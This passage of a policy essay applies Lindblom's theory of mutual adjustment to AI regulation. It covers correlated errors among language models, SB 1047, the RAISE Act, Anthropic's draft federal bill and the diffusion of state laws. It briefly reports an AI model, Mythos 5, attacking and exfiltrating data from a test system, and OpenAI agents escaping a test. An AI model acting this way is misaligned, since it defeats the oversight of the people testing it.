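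Part of this may come from faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the true one and be counted as sharing an error. But later work on other questions also finds shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If fifteen independent voters were each right 70% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time.

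At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the study describes as the group knowing the answer but being unable to recover it by voting. That description seems generous, because if each question had four options, fifteen random guessers would include at least one correct answer almost 99% of the time. Still, the gap between what some member of a group gets right and what the group concludes is the same one that separates Lindblom's two claims. A participant can have knowledge that doesn't affect the outcome, because nobody can tell who has it.

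Confidence is a poor guide to who knows the answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to repeat it when asked again. The sample is small, and the rate of identical wrong answers was not statistically significant.

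The choice of measure also affects how serious such overlap looks. Suppose two models each get 10 questions wrong out of 100, miss 5 of the same ones, and give the same wrong answer to 4. By Kim and colleagues' measure, they agree on 4 of the 5 questions that both got wrong, or 80%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) would instead divide by the 15 questions that at least one model got wrong, which gives 27%. The lower figure is more relevant to an evaluator who wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, because the second model correctly answers half of the questions that the first gets wrong.

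Kim and colleagues found that a model used to judge other models overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. This overrating was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, so a regulator that used an older model to grade a newer one could miss improvements.

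They also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, the share would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and human employers would have agreed about them too. But applicants whom the models misjudged had far fewer independent chances than there were employers.

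A body that wants an independent check on AI therefore gains more from a different kind of evidence than from another model or another reading of the same test results. AISI discovered Mythos 5's attack because its security staff noticed data leaving a test system, an observation that did not depend on any model's interpretation of what Mythos 5 was doing.

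## Partisan analysis in AI policy debates

One participant's knowledge can improve a policy only if others believe it, and they have good reason to distrust anyone with a stake in the outcome. Lindblom thought this distrust was less of an obstacle than it seems. He used the term "partisan analysis" for research and argument produced to persuade others of a position its sponsor already holds. He described it in *The Policy-Making Process* (1968) and defended it in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979), his reply to twenty years of criticism of his article on muddling through.

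### How persuasion produces information

In partisan discussion, an advocate argues from what the listener values, so he has to look for facts that he might otherwise ignore. State Senator Scott Wiener did this when he defended SB 1047, his 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. He wanted developers to test for catastrophic risks, but two investment firms that opposed him, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), were worried about startups. Wiener therefore wrote at length about startups in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, large or small, under ordinary liability law, whereas his bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and allowed only the attorney general to sue. A founder with no interest in catastrophic risk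 could still use this information.

In *Usable Knowledge* (1979), Lindblom and David Cohen argued that social science research seldom settles a policy dispute, because others can challenge the findings and people also rely heavily on ordinary knowledge. They concluded that a researcher who helps one side make its case may contribute as much as one who tries to give an authoritative answer.

A neutral analyst asks what a bill would cost and publishes the answer, whichever side it helps. A partisan analyst already supports or opposes the bill and looks for costs or savings that will persuade others. This affects which questions he asks and which results he publishes, but it doesn't make any particular result false. He is lying only if he asserts something he believes is untrue. Analysis also differs from bargaining, because bargaining changes what the listener stands to gain or lose, while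 analysis changes only what she believes about it. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a statement that AI companies will leave California is a forecast when an economist makes it but may also be a threat when the companies do.

Partisan analysis is likely to inform a decision only if opponents see an argument in time to answer it, the audience can judge the answers, and the two sides have roughly comparable resources. Suppose ten facts bear on a bill, five favouring each side, and nobody lies. If each side's researchers find four of the five facts that help them, a legislator hears a balanced case. If the supporters have the resources to find only one of theirs while the opponents still find four, she hears one fact for the bill and four against it. She could allow for this if she knew how hard each side had looked, but she seldom knows that.

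Facts that help neither side may never come out. Rowen doubted that mutual adjustment would often find the cheapest way to reach a goal, and mentioned a negotiated shipping subsidy that rewarded companies for overstaffing their ships. Someone who wants to defeat a safety rule has little reason to show how to make it cheaper. A supporter who is short of votes has more reason to do so, as Wiener's amendments would show.

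### Should the parties deliberate instead?

Supporters of deliberation want people to look for agreement together, and to be as willing to change their own minds as other people's. The political scientist Ian Shapiro opposes this view in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* (2017) but describes its appeal fairly. People who deliberate can draw on one another's experience, and they understand their disagreements better even when they fail to resolve them. Partisan analysis looks wasteful by comparison, because an advocate who finds a flaw in his own case has a reason to hide it, while a sincere deliberator would tell the others.

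Shapiro replies that no institution can make people act in good faith. Rules that require agreement also give power to anyone willing to refuse. A jury that must be unanimous may examine the evidence thoroughly, or it may give in to a stubborn member who has time to hold out. In his view, the British House of Lords deliberated best after 1911, when it had lost most of its powers and its members had less to fight over. He prefers open argument, in which each side tries to win and voters judge the result.

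Shapiro's position only partly supports Lindblom's. Shapiro wants two strong parties to compete, each with a programme for the whole country, and he distrusts bargaining among many groups. He also thinks policy should reflect how many people want something, not how intensely they want it, because wealth amplifies some people's intense preferences far more than others'. Lindblom, by contrast, counted responsiveness to intensity as a merit of mutual adjustment.

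Shapiro's argument is strong against giving deliberative bodies the power to decide, but weaker against advisory bodies, which he regards as harmless and of doubtful use. Nobody can use an advisory committee to force concessions from a government that is free to ignore it, and the committee may still collect evidence that both sides later use.

### The predicted burden of SB 1047

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model, to be able to shut the model down, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. From 2028 they would also have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called these requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. The committee did not estimate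 how many hours or dollars compliance would take.

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted a heavy burden on small companies. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that the bill would harm smaller developers "already at a disadvantage to today's tech giants" (Fortune, 2024). The industry association Chamber of Progress made a similar complaint in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Some of those giants were among the association's corporate partners, and they might have won less sympathy by arguing that the bill would burden them.

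The most detailed prediction came on 12 August in Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which appeared on a website of the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. Encina concluded that "substantial portions" of the state's AI industry would close or leave. It supported this mainly by showing how much California had to lose, including 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies. It did not estimate how much of this the bill would drive away, saying the industry was too young. Its figure of 111,259 jobs covered research and development across the physical, engineering and life sciences, so it must have included many jobs unrelated to AI.

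Encina's account of the burden on startups relied on an interview that a16z had published with one of its own partners. The partner had asked whether the $100 million threshold included researchers' salaries and the cost of acquiring data. The committee's June text appears to exclude both, since it counted only computing power, priced at the average market rate. Encina also thought companies might escape the bill by moving to another state. It did not address Wiener's explanation, given six weeks earlier, that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Encina misreported a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as a 32% increase, when it was about 132%. The error looks careless, since it understated Encina's own case.

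Wiener's letter was selective too. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but the bill, as summarized by the committee two weeks earlier, also allowed court action against an imminent risk. Anthropic gave better evidence on the burden, because it would have had to comply with the bill and knew what its own safety work involved. On 21 August it told the governor that the amended bill probably presented "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Its letter was weaker evidence about other developers, since a well-funded company can manage a burden that a smaller rival cannot.

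The bill changed a good deal during the debate. One problem was who should be responsible when a company fine-tunes, or further trains, somebody else's model. An early revision stopped treating a model as a derivative of the original once fine-tuning had used more than 25% as much computing power as the original training. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, called this "the big fix". By June the bill had a fixed limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations instead. In August Wiener added a cost threshold of $10 million, so a startup that adapted a large model cheaply would not take on the original developer's duties. Supporters of open-source AI had also worried that developers would have to be able to shut down copies outside their control, and Wiener clarified that they would not.

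Other August amendments removed the proposed state agency for frontier models, limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, and replaced the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care". They also eliminated the penalty of perjury. Y Combinator had warned that developers could go to jail just for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener had correctly replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, but he dropped the provision anyway, which suggests that an exaggerated objection can change a bill when answering it takes more effort than conceding.

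Those who wanted to defeat the bill had less reason to improve it. In July Wiener said he was still waiting for detailed proposals from Y Combinator and a16z. Anthropic, which wanted an amended bill, sent a long list of proposed changes. Amodei said in a post, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026), that he had spent weeks studying the bill, drafted several alternative structures for it and written most of the company's letter on amendments.

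Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that it would burden small developers. Amodei thinks the original bill had no chance, because every large AI company detested it and the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them became neutral. He also recalls an investor making an extreme threat to force Anthropic to oppose it. Amodei wrote this in defence of his own strategy, and it does not prove that the companies' opposition caused the veto. But if he is right, the amendments addressed many objections without removing the main obstacle.

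Newsom then appointed a group of experts to propose "workable guardrails", in the words of a California State Senate press release, based on an empirical study of frontier models. Wiener used the group's recommendations in a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law in 2025. The group could only advise, and it seems to have been more useful than Shapiro would expect. Bargaining continued nonetheless. Amodei says that Anthropic had offered a stronger draft, and that Wiener had to compromise until at least one other large developer was willing to be neutral.

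### An estimate in hours

A similar dispute over New York's RAISE Act, a bill on frontier models by Assemblymember Alex Bores, did produce estimates of compliance time. Rinehart (2025), who opposed the bill in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models how long a developer would need to comply with it. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

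Rinehart warned legislators not to dismiss such costs. But at an assumed $200 an hour, even 2,810 hours would cost $562,000, or about 0.6% of the $100 million a developer had to have spent on training for the bill to apply. Although Rinehart opposed the bill, the figures gave its supporters a useful argument for Bores's view, which Rinehart quoted, that most developers would not have to change much.

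The estimate is weak, because language models can share errors and nobody had checked their answers against a real company's records. Rinehart's think tank, AEI, had used the method before and concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than official sources did. Yet for one federal reporting rule, ChatGPT's first-year estimate was 280 hours, below the official estimate of 333.

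New York's final law protects small developers more directly than SB 1047 would have. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that changes agreed when the governor signed the act in December 2025 lowered its penalties and replaced its computing-cost threshold with a threshold of $500 million in revenue. Rinehart's estimate probably had little to do with this, since lawmakers were also bringing the act closer to California's SB 53.

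### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for regulating advanced AI. Some congressional offices wanted to see it as a bill, so Anthropic wrote a confidential draft and gave it to them. Politico published the draft on 16 October.

Under the draft, independent evaluators would examine frontier models and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce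 would first have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The draft would also override some state laws.

Critics found specific faults within days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, without any licence or official standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft would require a court to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users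 and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim acknowledged that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, soon replied in a statement, which *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Amodei then published a post on 7 December.

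| Criticism | Cimino in October | Amodei in December |
|---|---|---|
| It overrides too much state law | Promised to revise the wording | Agreed, and said federal rules should mainly set a minimum |
| Evaluators need no licence | Wanted a clearer role for states in setting standards for evaluators | Backed compulsory testing and audits, and evaluators with access like employees' |
| Courts make it too hard to block a model | Defended a "meaningful standard" but was open to discussion | Defended court review |
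| The danger thresholds are too high | Said it was probably time to reconsider them | Proposed no new figures |

Amodei's defence of court review is a good example of partisan analysis. Safety advocates want strict regulation, so he argued that courts would make it stricter. He wrote that an agency that can block any model at will may become undisciplined and approve too much, while one that has to justify itself to a court tends to be more rigorous. The argument is plausible, but he named no agencies that had behaved either way. It also leaves Calvin's objection unanswered, because Congress could keep court review and still tell judges to weigh the danger of leaving a model in use. Mowshowitz suggested letting the government stop a model first and allowing a quick court challenge afterwards.

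The criticism gave legislators better information, but it depended on a leak. Confidential drafts can help people discuss rough ideas frankly, and Amodei says Anthropic intended this one as only part of a longer process. He admits that the draft looked too much like a finished bill and that he had not read it. But while it stayed confidential, congressional offices could treat it as the leading safety company's request without hearing from the people best placed to find its weaknesses.

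In December, Amodei was unsure whether Anthropic would write legislative language again, and thought an informal framework for members of Congress to draw on might work better. He promised to judge state and federal bills by a list of measures that includes a waiting period to slow AI's role in improving itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic.

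### Lobbying and campaign money

Some lobbying money pays for partisan analysis, because advocates need staff to read bills and explain them in meetings. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Meta's total covers many subjects besides AI.

Campaign money can influence policy without informing anyone. The political committee Leading the Future, which favours light regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, including money from a16z and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Such groups can pay for advertisements that never mention AI, and a legislator who fears those advertisements may change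 her vote on a bill even if her opinion of it stays the same. Anthropic's donation made the contest less one-sided, but it also left supporters of regulation partly dependent on a company that the regulation would cover.

Developers' greatest advantage may be their control of information. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy and nine mentioned managing what information reaches policymakers. These are experts' opinions and do not measure how often influence changed a law. But they fit the dispute over SB 1047, where developers were best placed to know what their safety work cost and legislators had to vote without a reliable figure.

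## Jurisdictional competition and the spread of AI law

A legislature without a reliable estimate of a safety rule's cost can still look at what another legislature has done. Regulatory diffusion, the spread of a rule from one jurisdiction to others, is a form of mutual adjustment because legislatures are partisans too and no state can command another. When New York's lawmakers take a Californian law as given and write their own around it, they adjust parametrically, and fairly uniform rules can emerge without anyone planning them. The quality of those rules depends partly on why lawmakers copied them.

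### Four routes of diffusion

Political scientists usually distinguish four ways that laws spread between jurisdictions. In learning, lawmakers adopt a rule because experience elsewhere suggests it works. In competition, they respond to the economic effects of other jurisdictions' rules, for example because they fear companies will leave. In imitation, they copy a large or admired jurisdiction regardless of how well its rules work. Under pressure, which the literature calls coercion, a higher government or a stronger trading partner makes it hard to refuse.

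| Route | What lawmakers respond to | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Results elsewhere | Adoption follows evidence, and later versions fix faults that appeared in practice |
| Competition | Business they might lose or win | Places that compete for the same companies change their rules together |
| Imitation | The standing of the earlier adopter | Close copying of text, without waiting for results |
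| Pressure | Penalties, funds or market access that others control | Adoption follows a threat, and may end when the threat does |

Charles Shipan and Craig Volden found evidence of all four in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), which covered smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. Imitation faded faster than the other effects, and larger cities were better at learning from others. There is much less data on frontier AI. Three states passed similar laws within about a year, so the best evidence of why they did so is the wording and timing of the laws.

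### Races and the Brussels effect

A race to the bottom has the same structure as the testing game, with legislatures in place of developers. Each state relaxes its rules a little to attract employers, the others do the same, and all end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. The AI industry encourages fear of such a race, and *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites the industry's warnings that compliance costs will drive development to less restrictive places.

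A company's threat to move works only if moving would let it escape the rule. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated in the state, so a developer that moves from San Francisco to Austin must still comply unless it gives up its New York customers. States compete harder where location does matter, for example by offering tax exemptions to data centres.

Jurisdictions can also push one another toward stricter rules. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's strict limits on car emissions, which other states later adopted. Manufacturers that already build cleaner cars for one large market have less reason to oppose the same rule elsewhere, and may even want it imposed on their rivals.

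The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a related process in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). European Union rules often govern companies' conduct worldwide even where no other government has adopted them. She gave five conditions for this:

- The market is so large that companies will not abandon it.
- Its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce their rules.
- They choose stricter rules than other jurisdictions do.
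- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
- Companies cannot cheaply treat that market separately from the rest.

Bradford calls the result a de facto Brussels effect. It becomes de jure when other governments enact similar rules, often with support from companies that already follow them.

A little algebra shows when a firm will apply one strict rule everywhere. Suppose a developer earns V in the strict market and compliance there costs C. Extending the rule to its other markets would cost a further E, including any lost sales, while keeping a separate version for the strict market would cost D. The developer gains V − C − E from a single strict version, V − C − D from two versions, and nothing from leaving. It therefore chooses the single strict version if

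E < D and V > C + E.

If V is 100, C is 20, E is 10 and D is 30, one strict version yields 70 and two versions yield 50. If E rises to 60, two versions yield more. If E stays at 10 but V is only 25, the developer leaves.

For frontier AI, these costs vary by duty. A developer that tests a model before selling it in Illinois has tested the same model for every other market, so E is close to zero. A ban on one feature is easier to confine to a single market. Reporting deadlines fall in between, but a developer that must tell New York about an accident within 72 hours gains little by waiting 15 days to tell California.

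### California, New York and Illinois

The New York bill did not begin as a copy of California's SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, legislators approved it in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53. The original RAISE Act set its threshold by spending on computing, not by revenue, and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison of the two in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

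Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 repealed the act's main article and replaced it with one modelled on California's SB 53. Illinois followed in July. The day after California's governor signed SB 53, Lima-Strong's *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (2025) had suggested that the law could become a template for other states.

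| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed** | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| **In force** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| **Models covered** | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same |
| **"Large" developers** | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
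| **Catastrophic risk** | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| **Published framework** | Large developers describe how they "approach" ten topics | They describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same ten | California's wording |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
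| **Independent audit** | None | None | Every year |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **First official summary of incidents** | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The copying is easy to see in the laws' wording. SB 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with a finding that California leads the world in AI innovation and research, thanks to companies large and small and the state's "remarkable" universities. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) opens with the same sentence about New York. Both also list "wildfire forecasting" among the benefits of AI, though wildfires are a much bigger worry in California. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order and remains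 in use in state law, although President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In matching its law to California's, New York softened some provisions and strengthened others. The revenue test exempted some developers from the heavier duties, but New York also lowered the number of casualties that defines a catastrophe from 100 to 50, which broadened the definition. California had made the same change while drafting SB 53, as an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and added its own terms, including a register of large developers and their owners, fees to pay for the new regulator, and the power to issue further rules, which California's agency does not have. Large developers in California can set their own alternative to quarterly reports on the risks of using models internally, but in New York the regulator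 has to agree to it.

The near-final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its reporting deadline, penalties, register and fees from New York and its whistleblower protection from California. That protection includes an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 already contains almost the same provision, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the channel as an advance on California. An earlier Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act*, followed California even more closely. According to its official synopsis, it also included an official review of the law's definitions and a consortium, as SB 53 does.

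The main new requirement in Illinois is an annual audit. A large developer must hire an outside auditor in which it has no financial interest, give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and publish the auditor's report with sensitive material removed. New York's RAISE Act, as first introduced, also required outside auditors, but MultiState reports that an amendment removed them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois requirement as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

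The auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own published framework, and Illinois took its rules on frameworks from California. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, and only requires them to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass its audit. This may help explain why the Illinois bill met little resistance from the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, and it passed with broad bipartisan support, according to the Daily Herald.

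### Federal attempts to override state law

American states make these choices under the threat of preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prohibits them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In November Republican lawmakers revived the idea, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard".

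An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one's effect depends on courts and Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the laws in California and New York could be prime targets. The threat did not stop New York from finishing its amendments or Illinois from legislating. It may have encouraged both states to stay close to California's text, since states with matching laws are harder to accuse of creating a patchwork. But Hochul gave a different reason in her memorandum, and a wish to avoid preemption would not explain why Illinois added audits.

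The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill that critics compared with Anthropic's draft, began in June 2026 as part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the broader draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors collected comments for seven weeks, then narrowed the preemption and introduced the frontier part as a separate bill. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to an announcement collected by Capitol Releases. This is a small example of partisan discussion working as Lindblom hoped, since objections led to changes in the bill and those changes won over an opponent.

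The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Its sponsors want a uniform national standard, and much of what they propose resembles what the states had already enacted. In Lindblom's terms, Congress had to respond to a decision the states had already made. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft appeared shortly after the Illinois legislature passed its bill. This timing fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the same advocates and companies were advising both state and federal lawmakers.

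States also preempt local governments. California's law overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves regulation of frontier models to the state. Both states therefore accept the case for a single rule within their own borders.

By December 2026 Congress had still not overridden the three laws. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive the elections but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard. President Trump could veto such a standard.

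### The EU AI Act

The European Union legislated earlier and went further. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. It also sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while New York's maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million.

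The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code's deadlines for reporting harms range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other injuries and damage.

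In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone a different part of the Act. Under its Digital Omnibus, rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring could start as late as December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI inside regulated products could start as late as August 2028. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues quote Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who warned that the package would "let loose unsafe AI systems". The proposal would affect frontier developers less, because it did not postpone their main duties.

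Frontier AI meets some of Bradford's conditions. Europe is a large market, its consumers will not move to escape the Act, and a developer cannot make a model's training safe for Europeans alone. OpenAI's single governance framework for California and the EU looks like a de facto Brussels effect. But a developer can train one model for the world and still choose where to release it. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that handles both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation. The Commission may also be unable to recruit enough experts to question developers' technical claims.

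The de jure effect is less clear. Cooley lists several duties that the state laws share with parts of the AI Act, including risk assessments and incident reporting, but California could have taken these from developers' existing practices, which SB 53 mentions in its findings. The European link is explicit in one Illinois bill, which would let a developer satisfy one requirement by agreeing to be bound by the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, the article on codes of practice. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, by contrast, died when Parliament was prorogued. Counting only enacted laws leaves out such failures and overestimates how readily AI regulation spreads.

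### Copying before the results are in

A later law can correct an earlier one only if lawmakers have seen the earlier law's effects. SB 53 had been in force for less than three months when Hochul signed the amendments, and for about six months when Illinois's governor signed that state's law, two weeks before OpenAI discovered that its agents had escaped from a test. California does not have to begin producing annual summaries of incidents until 1 January 2027, the same day the laws in New York and Illinois take effect. Legislators in other states could not use California's public records law to get the incident reports either, because SB 53 exempts them.

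The later states still knew that a governor would sign such a law and that developers had not left California over it. They could also find weaknesses in SB 53 by reading it, without incident data. The law relied on developers' own accounts of their safety work, and Illinois's audit requirement is a reasonable response. New York's demand for frameworks "in detail" seems to address a similar worry about vague answers. But Illinois went back to California's looser wording, so its drafters either missed New York's change or did not consider it an improvement. Overall, the texts look more like imitation with a few reasoned changes than like learning from results.

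Jurisdictions can learn from each other's laws more easily when success is easy to measure. In a 2006 study of children's health insurance, Volden found that American states tended to copy states that had insured more poor children. Frontier AI laws aim to prevent catastrophes, which are rare, so lawmakers learn little from years without one. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year without a law and 1% with a law that works. Ten years without a catastrophe are about 82% likely if the law is useless and 90% likely if it works. After ten such years, someone who started out 50% confident that the law works would be only about 53% confident. Lawmakers who want to learn sooner need intermediate measures, such as how many incidents developers report late or how often auditors find that a company has departed from its own framework.

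Copying also makes agreement among states less informative, just as agreement among voters is less informative when they rely on the same report. A fourth state will be too confident if it counts the three laws as three separate judgements.

Statistical research on the spread of AI laws is at an early stage. Parinandi and colleagues (2024) studied AI legislation in the American states and found that liberal and Democratic legislators were more likely to support bills with consumer protections. Democrats controlled the government in all three states with frontier laws, so shared politics could have produced similar policies even without diffusion. The wording is better evidence of copying than the votes are, because shared politics could not have produced the same sentence about remarkable universities.

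### Conflicting rules and common standards

Law firms disagree about whether the three laws form a patchwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state-specific rules. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them essentially a national framework, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes a "de facto national compliance standard".

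The second view is closer to the truth for frontier developers. The laws use the same definitions, and none of their main duties forbids what another state requires. Developers mostly face duplication. Unless it arranges a different schedule, a large developer will have to send a summary of its internal risks to three agencies every quarter, or twelve filings a year, and report any serious accident to all three. This is a modest nuisance for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The complaint has more force across AI law as a whole. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 200 American state and federal laws and regulations on AI. Colorado's law on discrimination, for example, covers companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, and many of these have no large legal department.

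Supporters of state regulation often cite Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 argument that one state can serve as a laboratory for the rest. The argument is weaker for frontier AI than for most policies, because the same few developers sell the same models in every state. When they follow a strict state's rule nationwide, there is no comparison left to show whether the rule was worth having. For example, if they all meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and report to California at the same time, nobody can find out whether 72 hours works better than California's 15 days. States can still contribute by requiring developers to publish information that others can use, such as an audit report published in Illinois that California regulators can also read.

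Apart from allowing experiments, variety in state law lets a state act while Congress is deadlocked, and a mistake in one state's law is easier to contain than one in a federal ceiling. But a strict rule in one large state can govern products used by people elsewhere who had no vote on it. A federal floor would only partly solve this problem, because states could still set stricter rules.

Faveri and colleagues propose "regulatory interoperability", a deliberate overlap and consistency between rules that lets companies operate under several of them without starting afresh each time. They expect it to help trade and new companies, and to discourage firms from seeking out the weakest regulator. They also recognise a dilemma, since a distinct rule can improve on existing ones but complicates the system, while copying an existing rule simplifies the system but entrenches the rules already in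 place. Google's charitable arm funded their work, and Google would benefit from simpler compliance, but that does not make the dilemma any less real.

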